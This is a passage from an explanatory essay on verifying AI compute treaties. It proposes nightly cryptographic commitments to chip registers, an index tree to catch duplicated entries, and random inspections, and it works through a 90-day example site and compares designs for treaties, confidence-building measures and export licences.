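Daily codes would solve the problem of stale entries while revealing almost nothing. A state might refuse to send its full register every evening, but it would have little reason to object to sending a 32-byte code.

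Hiding the list creates one new way to cheat. A state that had diverted a thousand chips could list a thousand of its remaining chips twice, and show the same chip whenever either entry was selected for inspection. In an open register, a computer would find the duplicates at once.

One possible remedy is to adapt the North Korean scheme. Philippe and colleagues divide the country into a grid of 151,200 points and give each point a fixed place in the tree, whether or not it has a nuclear site. A state could keep a similar national index, with one fixed place for every chip that manufacturers report having made. For the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, the tree would need 25 levels. Each place would contain either "not ours" or the site and line number of the register entry for that chip.

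Whenever inspectors sampled a line of the declaration, the state would also open that chip's place in the index, which would have to point back to the same line. The index can point to only one of two duplicate lines, so a thousand duplicates would be as easy to detect as a thousand missing chips. The check would also reveal a chip listed at two sites in the same country. To catch chips on loan from another state, the inspectorate would ask the other parties to open the same place in their own indexes.

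### Ninety days at the example site

On day 1, the state declares 100,000 H100s in servers, totaling 98.9 million TFLOP/s, and nothing in storage. It also sends the first code. Over the quarter, technicians put 1,233 dead chips in the locked store and install new H100s in their place. The compute total doesn't change, but the register and its code change every day.

On day 20, the operator gives 14 days' notice that it will replace 4,550 H100s with 2,000 B200s. It plans to sell 4,000 of the old chips, in 500 servers, to another declared site and keep 550 as spares. The state reveals the register lines for the 4,000 chips, and the inspectorate checks them against the previous evening's code. This proves that the chips for sale were already on the site's register, so the operator can't substitute undeclared chips from elsewhere.

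The upgrade takes place on day 34. On day 40, the buyer confirms that 3,992 chips have arrived. One server is missing, so its eight chips stay on the seller's books until the carrier finds it in a warehouse two days later.

On day 60, inspectors arrive without warning. The register now has about 98,800 lines, including the dead chips in the store, and the inspectors use the random number to pick 230 of them. On average, the sample would contain 222 H100s in servers, five B200s, and three chips in the store. Suppose one of the H100s isn't in its server, and the technician says that it failed that morning. That could be true, and if so, the dead chip should be in the store. With about 14 failures a day, an honest site would have to give this answer in about 3% of inspections, and for two chips in the same inspection only about once in 2,000.

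The operator can't claim that the chip failed last week, because the previous evening's register lists it as installed, and the state sent the code before anyone knew which lines the inspectors would select. With an ordinary database, someone could have added a false failure record during the inspection.

On day 90, inspectors watch the destruction of the 1,233 dead chips, and the state opens their lines. The accounts for the quarter are:

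| | H100s in servers | B200s in servers | Working H100s in storage | Dead H100s in storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failures | −1,233 | 0 | 0 | +1,233 |
| Replacements | +1,233 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upgrade | −4,550 | +2,000 | +4,550 | 0 |
| Sale | 0 | 0 | −4,000 | 0 |
| Destruction | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1,233 |
| At the end | 95,450 | 2,000 | 550 | 0 |

The inspectorate sees this whole table. It also learns roughly 5,460 identifiers, nearly all for chips that have left the site. It can identify about 230 of the 98,000 chips still there; with a full register, it could identify all of them. If inspectors wanted to detect 130 missing chips instead of a thousand, they would learn roughly 1,770 identifiers per visit, so a stricter treaty would gradually reveal more.

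### What the commitment cannot prove

A commitment proves that the state hasn't changed its list, but not that the list was complete. If the state hid 5,000 chips in a secret data centre before sending the first code, all its codes would still be consistent with each other, and inspectors could check entries on the list for years without finding a problem.

Philippe and colleagues handle this with challenge inspections. If the United States suspected a location, North Korea would have to open that place in the tree. If the list included the site, inspectors could visit it later. If it didn't, they would go and look. Similarly, if someone found an H100 in a warehouse, the state would have to open that chip's place in the chip index, and it couldn't add the chip to its register afterward.

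The index would also allow a test that needs no tip. The inspectorate could pick chips at random from the manufacturers' lists and ask every party whether it has them. If all of them answered "not ours", nobody had declared the chip. If 1% of the world's chips were undeclared, 230 requests would give the inspectorate a 90% chance of finding at least one. For the same chance of finding one of a thousand hidden chips among 20.2 million, it would need about 46,500 requests. Computers could answer these quickly, but among the chips nobody claimed, those that honest owners had scrapped years ago would greatly outnumber the hidden ones. The test would work much better for chips made after the agreement began.

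Harack and colleagues explain that completeness is difficult because it is much harder for a state to show that something doesn't exist than to show that it does. They think it helps somewhat that the world's supply of chips is finite and roughly known, because the more chips the parties can account for, the fewer anyone can be hiding.

A commitment also fixes a false entry as firmly as a true one, so inspectors still have to examine the chips. It makes the register somewhat less useful too, because the inspectorate can search only the lines that the state has opened, whereas it can search every line of a full register for overdue repairs or odd patterns of failure whenever it likes. Opening the line of every chip that leaves the site restores much of the lost usefulness, because most false explanations involve chips that have supposedly left.

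A state could also cheat if it were able to make two different registers with the same code, because it could then show whichever one suited it. Researchers have done this with two PDF files under SHA-1, an older hash function. Philippe and colleagues recommend combining hash functions, so that each side can contribute one it trusts and the commitment holds as long as either function is secure. The United States and China would probably insist on this anyway.

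### Which version suits which agreement

A simpler option is to require serial numbers only at large sites. This is reasonable because inspectors can count every chip at a small site. At a minute per server, a site with 1,000 chips would take about two hours. But chips would drop out of the register whenever they moved from a large site to a small one, and a small site could borrow chips for the count. Scher and colleagues consider a related approach for the start of their agreement. States would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those above 10,000 in the following 30 days. They note that a staged start gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

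Another option is to record serial numbers only for chips that leave a site. This takes little effort and covers repairs, sales and destruction. However, nothing would show that the departing chips had ever been at the site, so a state could still buy dead chips elsewhere and present them in place of chips it had diverted. The full register in the MIRI draft avoids this problem and is simpler than any scheme with codes and trees, so states that are willing to hand it over should do so.

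In a low-trust agreement, the United States and China probably won't be willing to reveal all their chips, at least not the military ones. The combined design suits such an agreement best because it covers every chip but reveals only a few. Cankaya, also considering rival states, proposes the same arrangement for records of what chips compute. The owner keeps the records, the other side holds the codes, and random draws determine which records the owner must open for examination in a secure environment. He also wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate an anomaly, with more disclosed at each step until they can tell whether it came from error or malice. Similarly, a state that can't explain a missing chip could first reveal the list entries for that chip's server, then for the hall, and finally for the whole site.

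Cankaya argues that inspectors don't have to catch every attempt, because cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. A 50% chance of detection per visit might then be enough, and 69 checks would provide it if a thousand chips were missing. This seems reasonable for a state that wants a modest commercial advantage, but it is much less reassuring if a government thinks one secret training run could give it a decisive military lead. Hardly any penalty would outweigh that, so an agreement meant to deter such a government should require the larger samples.

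A confidence-building measure needs much less. Harack and colleagues note that such measures aren't meant to be verifiable, so two governments could exchange totals and counts by type once or twice a year. They could add the nightly code from the start, even without inspections. It would cost almost nothing, and if they later negotiated a treaty, each would already have committed to several years of records. A government could also do this alone. UNIDIR describes unilateral commitments that a state demonstrates with public protocols and open-source cryptography.

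For an export licence, the exporting country should ask for a full register of the chips it has licensed. The manufacturer already knows their serial numbers and the first buyer, so a commitment would hide very little. The buyer would report each chip that failed, moved or left, and the licensing authority could ask to see any of them. The authority would not need the site's compute total, which would also include chips from other suppliers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that unrestrained verification can expose sensitive information and concentrate power in the hands of whoever collects it. A licence that covers only the exporter's own chips reduces both risks.
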